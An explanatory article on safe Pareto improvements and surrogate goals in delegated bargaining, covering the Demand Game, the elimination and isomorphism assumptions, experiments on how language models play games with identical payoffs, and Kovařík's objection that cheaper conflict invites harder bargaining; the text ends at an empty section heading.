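# The outcome-correspondence assumption behind safe Pareto improvements, and the objections to it

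## Delegated games and the assumption that makes an improvement safe

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how several parties settle a conflict that is certain to leave each of them at least as well off as they would otherwise have been. Economists call one outcome a Pareto improvement on another when nobody does worse under it. Many bargains are Pareto improvements only on average, given some estimate of what would have happened without them, while an SPI needs no such estimate.

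In the theory, each party (a principal) hands a strategic decision to a delegate, which may be a person under contract or an AI system. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) proved in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* that principals can sometimes get a safe Pareto improvement just by changing the instructions they give their delegates. The proof assumes that the delegates would play the changed game in the way that matches how they would have played the original.

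The idea began as a way to make threats less harmful. Oesterheld proposed what are now called surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, while at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation concerned with conflict involving advanced AI, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the following year. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who fears that Bob will threaten her life to extort money. She arranges to care intensely about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If Bob believes her, he threatens to make the sphere instead, and if he carries out the threat, Alice is still alive. She may well still pay him. Baumann wanted Alice to respond to threats as she did before the change. He also wanted threats to remain about as attractive to Bob,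 since a change that hurt Bob might give him a reason to punish her. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) first formalised a general version of this mathematically, in a conference paper with the same title as the 2022 journal article.

### Two countries and a desert

Their running example is the Demand Game. Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have just found oil. Each country chooses whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to raise an army. That gives four actions: demand with the military (DM), refrain with the military (RM), demand by sending only the country's leader (DL), and refrain without an army (RL). A payoff table lists what each country gets from every pair of choices, Aliceland's payoff first. These are the figures in Oesterheld and Conitzer's full-length draft (the conference paper has −5, −5 for war):

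| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | RM | DM | RL | DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| DM | 2, 0 | −3, −3 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| RL | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| DL | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two armed demands mean war, at −3 each. A country without an army that meets one with an army suffers an invasion, at −5.

One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does. Both armed actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones, so a competent player raises an army, and only the four cells at the top left matter. A Nash equilibrium is a result in which neither side gains by switching alone. Those four cells contain two equilibria in which neither country chooses at random: Aliceland demands and Bobbesia refrains, or the reverse. The payoffs do not determine which one will occur. If each country plays for the equilibrium it prefers,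 both demand and they fight.

Each parliament delegates this choice to a commission, one led by Alice and the other by Bob, and tells it to make whatever demands it thinks best for the country. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the usual reason for delegating, that the delegate is better placed to judge. They set aside the usual problem with delegation by assuming that the delegates have no interests that conflict with their principals'.

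To agree on something better than what the commissions would achieve on average, the parliaments would have to work out that average themselves, and they delegated that calculation. There is also no accepted procedure for predicting which equilibrium skilled players will reach; Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that even principals with firm beliefs may have conflicting ones. If each parliament expects its own commission to win the desert, for a payoff of 2, no fixed outcome or lottery over outcomes gives both what they expect, because no cell of the Demand Game has payoffs that add up to more than 2. Each parliament may also feign that confidence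 as a bargaining tactic.

### Building the transformed game

The principals can get round this by changing two things about the game.

The countries first forbid their delegates to raise armies, which leaves DL and RL. This restriction alone would not be safe. With the true payoffs, demanding now strictly dominates refraining (1 against 0 if the other side demands, 2 against 1 if it refrains), so both delegates would demand and each country would get 1. That is better than war, but a country that would have won the desert outright in the default game loses a point by agreeing to disarm.

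So the principals also change the delegates' goals, telling them to treat the double demand (DL, DL), which is really worth 1 to each country, as if it were war and worth −3. They could do this with a pay scheme that cuts both commissions heavily whenever both leaders turn up to claim the desert. The delegates then face the same four pairs of payoffs as in the armed game, so whatever reasoning would have led Bob to back down there applies here too. The double demand plays the same role as Baumann's sphere, because the delegates work hard to avoid it but the principals can tolerate it.

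### What "safe" means, formally

Write Γ for the default game and u(a) for the principals' true payoffs at an outcome a. A transformed game Γ′ uses some or all of the same actions, with whatever payoffs the principals choose to assign. Write Π(Γ) for the outcome that the delegates would reach in Γ. Then Γ′ is an SPI on Γ if

u(Π(Γ′)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every principal, with certainty.

It is a strict SPI if some principal also has a positive probability of doing better. Both sides of the comparison use the true payoffs u, and the invented payoffs affect only how the delegates play.

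Only one of the two games is played, so the inequality compares the actual outcome with what would have happened in the other game. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) treat Π as a policy that assigns an outcome to every game. The principals do not know which policy their delegates follow, and "with certainty" means the inequality holds for every policy the principals consider possible.

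To establish that, they need some link between play in one game and play in another. An outcome correspondence is such a link. Let Φ be a rule that attaches to each outcome of Γ a set of outcomes of Γ′. The notation Γ ∼Φ Γ′ means that

Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

If the delegates would reach outcome a in Γ, then in Γ′ they would reach one of the outcomes in Φ(a). The smaller Φ(a) is, the stronger the claim. The claim is trivial if Φ(a) contains every outcome of Γ′, and if Φ(a) is empty, the claim is that the delegates never reach a. Correspondences can also be chained, so a link from Γ to a second game and a link from the second to a third give a link from Γ to the third.

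Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that Γ′ is an SPI on Γ exactly when there is a Pareto-improving correspondence Φ from Γ to Γ′, meaning that for each outcome a of Γ, every outcome in Φ(a) is at least as good as a for every principal. The proof that such a correspondence is sufficient is immediate, because if the delegates would have reached a in Γ, they reach an outcome in Φ(a) in Γ′, which is at least as good for every principal.

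For the other direction, suppose that Γ′ is an SPI, and let Φ(a) be the set of all outcomes of Γ′ that are at least as good as a for everyone. This Φ is Pareto-improving by construction, and because Γ′ is an SPI, the delegates' outcome always lies inside it. This half of the proof does little more than restate the definition, and the theorem as a whole contains no information about how delegates behave. But it shows that, outside trivial cases such as a game with one outcome that everybody likes best, anyone who claims to have found an SPI is also making a claim about how play in one game corresponds to play in another.

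### The two assumptions

Oesterheld and Conitzer supply that information with two assumptions. They regard both as fairly weak, and game theorists have long discussed versions of each.

Under the elimination assumption, delegates never play an action that is strictly dominated in Γ, and deleting it does not change what they do. Φ sends every outcome that involves the deleted action to the empty set and every other outcome to itself. Because correspondences can be composed, the principals can apply the assumption repeatedly, deleting actions that become dominated only after others are deleted.

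The isomorphism assumption covers games with the same structure. Two games are isomorphic if the actions of each player in one can be paired off with that player's actions in the other so that the payoffs match, up to a change of scale. Precisely, for each player i there must be a positive number λᵢ and a number cᵢ such that

uᵢ(a) = λᵢ · uᵢ′(Φ(a)) + cᵢ

for every outcome a, where Φ(a) is the paired outcome and uᵢ and uᵢ′ are the player's payoffs in the two games. The assumption is that if two games contain no strictly dominated actions and are isomorphic, then delegates play them in matching ways: Γ ∼Φ Γ′ for at least one isomorphism Φ.

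The assumption requires outcomes to correspond under "at least one" isomorphism, rather than all of them, because of games like Rock–Paper–Scissors, which is isomorphic to itself if Rock is mapped to Paper, Paper to Scissors, and Scissors to Rock. If outcomes had to correspond under that isomorphism, delegates who play Rock would also have to play Paper in the same game. The looser wording doesn't make SPIs harder to find, since Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if one isomorphism between two games is Pareto-improving, all isomorphisms between them are.

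The numbers λᵢ and cᵢ allow a game to count as the same after each player's payoffs are separately rescaled or shifted. The Demand Game example does not need this, but other SPIs do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a version of Chicken in which two players may Dare or Swerve. If both Dare, each gets −9. If only one Dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both Swerve, each gets 3. The second player can also Concede, a strictly dominated action that gives the first player 8 and the second 0.

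The players agree to write "Dare" or "Swerve" on slips of paper and to settle the real game according to what the slips show, with side payments. If the slips show Dare and Swerve, they play Dare and Concede for (8, 0), and the first player pays the second 3, for (5, 3). Every old payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the payoff from a clash rises from −9 to −2, and no outcome is worse for anyone. The players choose for themselves, without pretending anything about payoffs. Although a clash is now milder and every gap between payoffs has halved, the isomorphism assumption implies that they Dare exactly when they would have Dared before.

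### Deriving the result

For the Demand Game the derivation takes two steps. The elimination assumption, applied once to each country's DL and once to each country's RL, links the default game to the smaller game in which both countries have armies. No strictly dominated action remains there. That smaller game is isomorphic to the transformed game, with DM paired with DL and RM with RL, λ = 1 and c = 0, so the isomorphism assumption links those two. Chaining the links gives a correspondence from the default game to the transformed one:

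| Outcome in the default game | True payoffs | Matching outcome in the transformed game | Payoffs the delegates play for | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM (war) | −3, −3 | DL, DL | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | 2, 0 | DL, RL | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | 0, 2 | RL, DL | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | 1, 1 | RL, RL | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country does worse in any row, so the correspondence is Pareto-improving and, by the theorem, the transformed game is an SPI. The SPI is strict if the delegates had any chance of going to war.

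The two assumptions matter to different degrees in different games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting strictly dominates cooperating, the elimination assumption alone implies that both delegates defect, which is enough to make telling both to cooperate an SPI. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that under the two assumptions there are only two kinds of SPI: once the dominated actions are removed, either every outcome of the new game is at least as good for everyone as every outcome of the old one, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or a Pareto-improving isomorphism connects the two games. Bargaining problems like the Demand Game, where one player could win outright, need the isomorphism. In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld define an SPI by these conditions, which makes the theory shorter but no less dependent on the assumptions.

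Suppose the delegates play the Demand Game's only symmetric equilibrium, in which each demands with probability 1/4. If the other side demands that often, demanding pays ¼ × (−3) + ¾ × 2 = 0.75 and refraining pays ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75, so neither delegate gains by switching. Both delegates demand, causing war, with probability 1/16. In the transformed game the delegates behave the same way, but in those cases each country gets 1 instead of −3. Each country's expected payoff therefore rises by 4/16, from 0.75 to 1.

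The SPI argument does not use these probabilities. If the chance of war by default is q, each country gains 4q on average, which is never negative. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention the symmetric equilibrium but do not rely on it, because many games are not symmetric and have no such obvious candidate.

### Instructions that depend on each other

If Aliceland simply tells its commission to leave the army at home, Bobbesia can still send its own army and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. Each principal therefore tells its delegate to play the transformed game if the other principal's instruction is identical, and to play DM otherwise. This technique comes from work on program equilibrium, in which every player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before choosing an action. With human delegates, the principals could use contracts that refer to one another.

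A country that submits any other instruction now faces an armed demand. Its best response is to refrain with its army ready, which gives it a payoff of 0. As long as default play would have given it an average payoff of at least 0, it gains nothing by deviating, and the pair of conditional instructions is an equilibrium between the principals. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove the same for every SPI, provided that default play gives each principal at least its minimax value, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. This condition does depend on the average payoff of default play, but it requires only a lower bound on that average.

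Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that conditional programs can sustain, in equilibrium, practically any feasible division that gives each player at least its minimax value. In the Demand Game that includes giving the whole desert to Aliceland, so being an equilibrium does not distinguish the SPI from other outcomes. The SPI's advantage is that both parliaments can accept it while disagreeing completely about who would have won. The conditional instructions can also play a larger role than they do here. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), define SPIs directly as changes to the programs that the players submit.

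## Why delegates might play matching games alike, and when they would not

The change to the Demand Game is safe only if the two assumptions are true of the delegates. Oesterheld and Conitzer defend the assumptions by citing precedents in game theory and arguing that the two are consistent with each other, but they don't appeal to experiments. Existing experiments suggest that people and language models often respond to how a game is described as well as to its payoffs.

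### Precedents in game theory

Elimination is the less controversial assumption. Game theorists routinely delete strictly dominated actions, one after another, before they analyse a game, and no Nash equilibrium includes an action deleted this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that people have rarely questioned the practice. But to satisfy the assumption, delegates must do slightly more than avoid dominated actions, because deleting those actions must also leave their choice among the remaining ones unchanged. A delegate who chose between two undominated actions by counting how many others each dominates would violate the assumption, even if he never played a dominated action.

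Oesterheld and Conitzer cite John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten for the isomorphism assumption, because they discussed similar requirements in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. If a theory of good play depends only on payoffs, it must prescribe matching play in games with matching payoffs. Harsanyi and Selten also counted two games as the same when the players had swapped places. Oesterheld and Conitzer keep each player fixed, which makes their assumption weaker. It allows Alice to demand and Bob to refrain in the Demand Game, even though the two countries' positions are identical, as long as Alice and Bob make the corresponding choices in the transformed game.

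### Delegates who play from a book

To show that the two assumptions don't contradict each other, Oesterheld and Conitzer sketch delegates who satisfy both. Each delegate owns a book with one game on each page. No game in the book has strictly dominated actions, and every game without such actions is isomorphic to exactly one game in the book. Both books contain the same games. Each page also lists an action for the owner to take, and the actions listed in the two books may produce a bad outcome together.

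To play a game, a delegate deletes strictly dominated actions until none remain, finds the page with the matching game, translates the actions into the page's numbering and plays the one listed. If there are several ways to translate, all the delegates use the same fixed rule to choose one. In games where a sensible player would randomise, the printer has already chosen the listed action at random.

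These delegates satisfy the elimination assumption because the order in which a player deletes strictly dominated actions never affects what is left, so they turn to the same page whether or not a game includes a strictly dominated action. They satisfy the isomorphism assumption because they turn to the same page for matching games. If both books list "demand" on the page for the Demand Game, Alice and Bob go to war by default, and in the transformed game they both send their leaders.

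The construction is useful because it shows that the assumptions don't contradict each other, and a proof from contradictory assumptions would be worthless. But it is not evidence about real delegates. It is equally possible for delegates to own two books with different advice, one for disputes between armies and one for disputes between unarmed leaders, and these delegates would violate the isomorphism assumption. The delegates with one book satisfy it because the advice in their book depends only on payoffs, and the dispute is about whether real delegates also ignore everything else.

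### Labels and context

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people often coordinate on features that a payoff table omits, which he called focal points. If two people win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, the payoffs favour neither side, but most people say heads. They might choose differently if the sides had other names.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that if context affects play, it belongs in the description of the game. The isomorphism assumption then either does not apply or requires the principals to translate the context along with the actions. Their paper does not formalise this and assumes that no context matters to the decision.

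This reply protects the assumption by applying it to fewer games. The default Demand Game involves two armies, and the transformed one involves two leaders arriving in a desert. A commission might find it natural to stand firm with troops behind it but to compromise in a meeting. If so, the games do not match in the sense the reply requires, even though their payoffs do. Principals can easily preserve some of the context. In the version of Chicken where players write their moves on slips of paper, for example, the moves keep their original names, "Dare" and "Swerve". The atmosphere of a military standoff is harder to preserve.

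### Games that match in several ways

When two games match in several ways, the principals may not know which isomorphism the delegates follow. If one isomorphism is safe, they all are, because two isomorphisms between the same games can differ only by a symmetry of the default game, which is a reshuffling of its actions that preserves its structure. In a finite game, a symmetry cannot change an outcome's payoffs, since each player's highest payoff must map to the highest and the lowest to the lowest. So if one isomorphism improves on the default payoffs, the other does too.

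Symmetry also explains why the assumption covers only games without dominated actions. Suppose one version of Rock–Paper–Scissors adds a foolish action, "resign, and pay the opponent $10 if they play Rock", and a second version adds the same action but with the payment due if they play Paper. The only isomorphism between the two versions maps Rock to Paper, so if the assumption covered these games, a delegate who plays Rock in the first would have to play Paper in the second. But by the elimination assumption, the foolish actions make no difference, so that delegate plays Rock in both. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the contradiction by requiring delegates to delete dominated actions first.

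### Repeated play and further commitments

Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that eliminating strictly dominated actions "becomes implausible if the game is not played in the usual way". In most games, it is plausible only if the delegates cannot make binding commitments of their own, delegate again or play the game repeatedly. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player may cooperate now so that the other player cooperates later, even though defecting strictly dominates cooperating in any single round.

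Suppose the two commissions could sign their own treaty. By default, they might agree to leave their armies at home and send their leaders, for a payoff of 1 each. The derivation rules out that outcome because it assumes the delegates never play the unarmed actions. If the commissions reached (2, 0) in the transformed game, Bobbesia would be worse off than by default. The scheme therefore needs principals who can make binding conditional commitments and delegates who cannot. That may be reasonable for a commission working under a narrow contract, but it is less obviously so for a delegate with all of its principal's powers.

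### Why weak dominance will not do

Principals could find more SPIs if they could delete more actions. One action weakly dominates another if it is never worse and is sometimes better. The trouble is that the result of deleting weakly dominated actions can depend on the order. In this game, the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
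| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. Deleting Top first makes Right weakly dominate Left, so the column player chooses Right. Deleting Bottom first makes Left weakly dominate Right, so the column player chooses Left. An elimination assumption for weak dominance would imply both choices with certainty, so no delegate can satisfy it.

Other extensions are consistent. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention deleting actions that a random mixture of other actions strictly dominates, and merging duplicate actions. Merging would help in a Demand Game where Aliceland has an extra way to demand with its army that gives the same payoffs as DM against an armed opponent and slightly different payoffs against an unarmed one. With this small change to the game, the two basic assumptions yield no useful SPI. If the principals also assume a rule for duplicates, they can remove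 the extra action and recover the usual SPI.

### What a mismatch costs

Even if the assumptions fail in the Demand Game, there is still no war. Without armies, the true payoffs add up to 2 in every outcome. But the principals lose the guarantee about how they divide those 2 points.

| Outcome by default | True payoffs | Transformed outcomes that leave neither country worse off |
|---|---|---|
| DM, DM (war) | −3, −3 | All four |
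| DM, RM | 2, 0 | Only DL, RL |
| RM, DM | 0, 2 | Only RL, DL |
| RM, RM | 1, 1 | RL, RL or DL, DL |

If the delegates would have fought, any outcome of the transformed game is better for both countries. If they would have settled peacefully, the transformed game has to produce the same division, because any other division gives one country more at the other's expense.

If the delegates ignore the invented penalty and respond to the true payoffs, both demand and each country gets 1, just as if the principals had banned armies and changed nothing else. Let p be the chance that Aliceland would have won by default, r the chance that Bobbesia would have, and q the chance of war. On average, Aliceland's payoff changes by r − p + 4q and Bobbesia's by p − r + 4q. With p = 0.7, r = 0.1 and q = 0.1, Aliceland loses 0.2 and Bobbesia gains 1. The two changes add up to 8q, so the countries together gain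 whenever war was possible, and at most one can lose on average. But if each parliament is confident that its own commission would have won, each may expect to lose and refuse the change.

Occasional mismatches do less damage. If the delegates reach an outcome other than the matching one with probability m, a country loses at most 2 points from a mismatch, so each country still gains at least 4q − 2m on average. When q, the chance of war, is 1/16, as in the symmetric equilibrium, both countries gain on average if m is below 1/8. This is a reasonable deal, but the principals have to estimate both probabilities to know they are getting it, and SPIs were supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

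### Experiments on games with the same payoffs

How people play a game depends on more than its payoffs. Liberman, Samuels and Ross showed that people cooperate at different rates in the same Prisoner's Dilemma depending on whether its name suggests a community or a market (cited in Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, *Same Game, Different Story*, 2026).

Lorè and Heydari published a similar test of language models in 2024. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 four games, each set in five different stories, and ran every combination 300 times. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues compared two of the stories, a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends looking for a compromise. They read the cooperation rates off the published charts, so their figures are approximate.

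| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, business | Prisoner's Dilemma, friends | Chicken, business | Chicken, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 32.3% | 13.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 98.7% | 0% | 99.0% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3.3% | 91.3% | 14.0% | 93.0% |

The Chicken results are most relevant to the isomorphism assumption, because Chicken has no dominated actions and shares the structure of the Demand Game between armed countries. Two GPT-4 delegates would have clashed every time in the business version and nearly always compromised in the friendly version. The Prisoner's Dilemma results are evidence against the elimination assumption, since a model that cooperates is playing a strictly dominated action.

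These models are old, but newer studies also find that a game's description affects how models play it. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which four models played the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves while the researchers changed the prompt one feature at a time. When the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time, and rescaling the payoffs made no difference. When the actions were called Circle and Square, all four models played an erratic mixture. The samples were small, with at most six runs per model and condition. Still, the isomorphism assumption predicts that rescaling the payoffs won't change play, and here that result seems to have come from the word "Cooperate" rather than from any grasp of the game's structure.

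The amount of story in a game also affects how models play it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reduced 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas to their payoffs, and the vast majority of models chose the Nash equilibrium. Adding explicit payoffs to a realistic scenario also made the models more self-interested. This is a difficulty for SPIs because the default game is usually a real conflict with a history, while the transformed game may be a table of invented payoffs.

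Some of the dependence on labels may arise late in a model's decision. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers renamed or reordered the actions in repeated games. The models' inferences about their opponents barely changed, but their choices favoured particular letters. A model could therefore understand two matching games equally well and still play them differently.

A defender of the assumption can again appeal to context and say that a model among "friends" is playing for more than the listed payoffs, so the two games do not really match. The principals would still need to know which parts of a description their delegates respond to, and language models evidently respond to details as small as a label.

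The formal papers on SPIs do not base their assumptions on evidence of this kind. The closest test in the SPI literature is by Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a language model's user. Each scenario has a default threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements against the user's business, and a surrogate threat that costs the threatener the same amount, such as burning $100. They tried to make the model respond to both threats in the same way.

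Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked much worse than the alternatives. One alternative was to fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own responses to the default threats. Another was a three-step procedure. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it in a fresh context as the default threat, and then responded to that version in a third context that didn't mention surrogate goals. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure matched the default responses about equally well, and the three-step procedure had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. A fourth method used the same three steps but added fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

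Oesterheld and colleagues separated the contexts partly because a model that knows a threat is harmless to its user might be less inclined to give in. This is the same failure as the commissions ignoring the invented penalty. The book prevents it by sending both situations to the same page, and the three-step procedure works in much the same way. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model decides only about the default threat. Principals who build their own delegates may therefore be able to engineer the correspondence, but the other side must also believe they have.

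### What later papers do with the assumptions

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) let the principals assume whatever correspondences they find plausible and ask which safe improvements follow. A proposed improvement is safe if no way of playing all the games that fits the assumptions makes anyone worse off, so a single counterexample refutes it. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that checking this is co-NP-complete, so no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP. This holds even when the assumptions include elimination and isomorphism and the games are small.

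The hard cases need unusual assumptions, which focal points might justify. If the assumptions are max-closed, simple rules such as chaining one correspondence to the next are enough to find every safe improvement in polynomial time. An assumption is max-closed if one can rank each game's outcomes so that, whenever two pairs of outcomes correspond, the higher-ranked of the two outcomes in one game also corresponds to the higher-ranked of the two in the other. The elimination and isomorphism assumptions are both max-closed.

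Another assumption does not require the games to have identical structure. Suppose two players do best by both choosing High, for 8 each, but can play safe by choosing Low, for 7 each. If the payoffs change so that High becomes more attractive to both, it seems reasonable that anyone who would have chosen High before will still choose it, while anyone who would have chosen Low might choose either. An assumption like this makes a weaker claim about behaviour, and principals may find it easier to believe.

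Sauerberg and Oesterheld keep essentially the original two assumptions but change what the principals promise. An outsider can hardly verify that a delegate is acting on invented payoffs, especially if the decision is made in the mind of someone with a stake in the result, so they study promises that observers can check after play. In one example, Alice can slip loopholes into a contract, and Bob protects himself by insisting on a simple one. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept a more flexible contract, and the two face the same bargaining problem as before with every payoff one point higher. Delegates who respond to the true payoffs are no longer a problem, because nobody has to act on invented ones. The argument still assumes that the players would bargain over the better contract as they would have bargained over the worse one.

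Requiring delegates to act on true payoffs also limits what the principals can do. In the slips-of-paper scheme, a single rescaling and shift must apply to all of a player's payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in a two-player game with two or more Pareto-optimal outcomes, such a scheme cannot improve anything while preserving the game's structure. The Demand Game meets this condition. Aliceland's payoffs of 2 and 0 from the two outright victories must stay the same, and any rescaling and shift that leaves two different numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, including the −3 for war. The standard example of an SPI therefore depends on delegates who act on payoffs that their principals do not have.

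Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a way to avoid the isomorphism assumption. Suppose all the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, perhaps because everyone knows they will follow the advice in a forthcoming paper. They can then agree to carry out those actions unless the result is war, and to replace war with a peaceful division. The delegates never play a second game, so nobody has to predict how they would play it. An SPI of this kind exists whenever some outcome that survives elimination allows a Pareto improvement. The agreement is safe relative to the defaults the players reveal, provided they do not choose more aggressive defaults because they know war will be replaced.

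## The objection that cheaper conflict makes parties bargain harder

Even if delegates satisfy both assumptions, an SPI can leave a principal worse off than if nobody had ever thought of SPIs. The assumptions link a delegate's play in one game to its play in another, but they do not cover how the delegate got its policy. A principal who knows that conflict has become less harmful has a reason to want a tougher bargaining policy.

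Vojtěch Kovařík set out this objection in *Formalizing Objections against Surrogate Goals* (2021). He argues that SPIs work fully as intended only under the extra assumption that, outside the situation where the SPI applies, principals and delegates act as if SPIs did not exist, at least for strategic purposes. He imagines that the delegates have already left and their decisions are binding. A "Surrogate Fairy", whose existence nobody suspected, then offers the principals a contract that replaces the worst outcomes with milder ones. They can sign without worry because nobody prepared for her visit. If they had expected her, they might have sent different delegates.

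Kovařík acknowledges that Oesterheld and Conitzer knew this assumption was needed. He singles it out because he thinks whether SPIs work may depend on it. He claims only that, without it, SPIs may work less well than readers of their paper would expect.

A change of policy may also be very hard to detect. A principal could tell an AI delegate to make itself more aggressive and leave no trace of the change. Another principal might gradually come to favour tough negotiators without realising why.

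### The caravan and the bandits

In Kovařík's example, a caravan carries goods that would bring $10 in profit. The caravan and the bandits each spend $1 on food, though bandits who leave the caravan alone can forage instead. If the bandits ambush the caravan and it gives in, the commotion ruins $2 worth of goods and the two sides split the other $8, so each has a payoff of 3 after food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures both sides, and each has a payoff of −2.

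This game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the bandits ambush and the caravan gives in. In the other, the caravan would resist with probability at least 3/5, which is enough to make an ambush unprofitable, so the bandits stay away. Kovařík takes the ambush as the default because people would have little reason to be bandits if they never robbed anyone.

Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they had weapons. The caravan's payoff comes first:

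| Default outcome | Payoffs | Matching outcome under the SPI | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed demand, caravan gives in | 3, 3 | Unarmed demand, caravan gives in | 4, 4 |
| Armed demand, caravan resists | −2, −2 | Unarmed demand, caravan resists | 9, −1 |
| Bandits leave caravan alone | 9, 0 | Bandits leave caravan alone | 9, 0 |

Neither side does worse in any row. If play stays the same, (3, 3) becomes (4, 4), because an unarmed robbery ruins no goods. Kovařík has to assume separately that nobody uses the unarmed options by default, because giving in to unarmed bandits is only weakly dominated, so the elimination assumption does not cover it.

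Now suppose the merchant who owns the caravan chooses its policy, knowing that the SPI is available. The merchant is always willing to use the SPI, the bandits always demand something, and their leader decides whether they use the SPI.

| | Bandits refuse the SPI | Bandits use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandits do better with the SPI whatever the caravan does (4 instead of 3, or −1 instead of −2). But a merchant who expects them to use it does better by resisting, which yields 9 instead of 4. The only equilibrium is therefore (9, −1), and the bandits get −1 instead of the 3 they would have had without SPIs.

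Formally, the SPI is still safe. If the caravan resists, the bandits are better off without weapons than with them, as the correspondence implies. But the caravan resists only because it expects them to come unarmed. The inequality that defines an SPI holds the delegates' policy fixed, so it leaves out any loss caused by a change in that policy.

### When a useful partner withdraws

If the bandits can give up robbery and become farmers for a payoff of 1, they do, and the caravan travels in peace. But the same incentives can drive away someone useful. Kovařík replaces the bandits with rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters, and keeps the other payoffs the same. If the rangers leave, a merchant who still makes the journey loses 1, so the merchant stays at home for 0 while the rangers get 1 elsewhere. This outcome, (0, 1), is the only equilibrium when the SPI is available. Without the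 SPI, (3, 3) would also be an equilibrium, so an option meant to help both sides can leave both worse off.

This can also happen without planning if many merchants and many bandit groups meet at random and policies that earn more become more common. Bandits who use the SPI do better than those who refuse, so their share of the bandit population, s, grows. A caravan that resists earns 9s − 2(1 − s) on average, and one that gives in earns 4s + 3(1 − s). Once s exceeds ½, resisting earns more, so resistance spreads too, even if each merchant only copies whoever did well last season.

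Other settings give different results. If the two sides meet indefinitely, the bandits can threaten to bring their weapons back whenever the caravan starts resisting, so (4, 4) can last. If the bandits can visibly commit before the merchant chooses, they should refuse the SPI, because the merchant will then give in and get 3 rather than resist and get −2. The worst case is a race in which each side believes it is committing first. The merchant commits to resisting and the bandits to keeping their weapons, each expecting the other to adapt, and they end up in the armed fight the SPI was meant to prevent.

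### Oesterheld's lawyers

Oesterheld replied that he knew about the problem and did not find the extra assumption so unrealistic. He agreed that some cases are difficult. For example, if he plans to give an AI system a surrogate goal in 20 years and trains his systems differently in the meantime because of that plan, the correspondence no longer holds. But an agent that immediately changes its own goals makes all its later decisions with the new goals, so it has no period in which to exploit the change. Isolated interactions are also easier, because if the delegate makes every decision, only the delegate has to act as it would in a world without SPIs.

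In his most concrete example, two principals each send a lawyer to a meeting and sign a contract to pay both lawyers in proportion to the payoffs of the transformed game, and to pay them nothing else. Even if the lawyers know that their clients do not mind the milder conflict, they still want to avoid it because it cuts their fees. Each lawyer therefore has good reason to ignore a client's pleas never to give in.

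Oesterheld admits that the choice of lawyer remains a problem. A principal who is hiring for one case and knows which lawyers are hawkish may pick a more hawkish one because of the SPI. The effect could be large in the Demand Game. Suppose Bobbesia's commission demands the desert with probability 1/4, as in the symmetric equilibrium. In the default game, Aliceland gains nothing by appointing a commission that always demands, since it gets 0.75 either way. In the transformed game, such a commission brings Aliceland ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 2 = 1.75. Bobbesia is left with 0.25, well below its default of 0.75, even if the payments to the commissions are exactly right.

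Oesterheld doubts that people can easily tell how hawkish a lawyer is, and notes that many clients would just use their usual lawyer. Kovařík suspects that people are better at picking hawkish lawyers than they realise. He expects the scheme to work best for one-off events, where selection has had little chance to operate.

### Committing to an old policy

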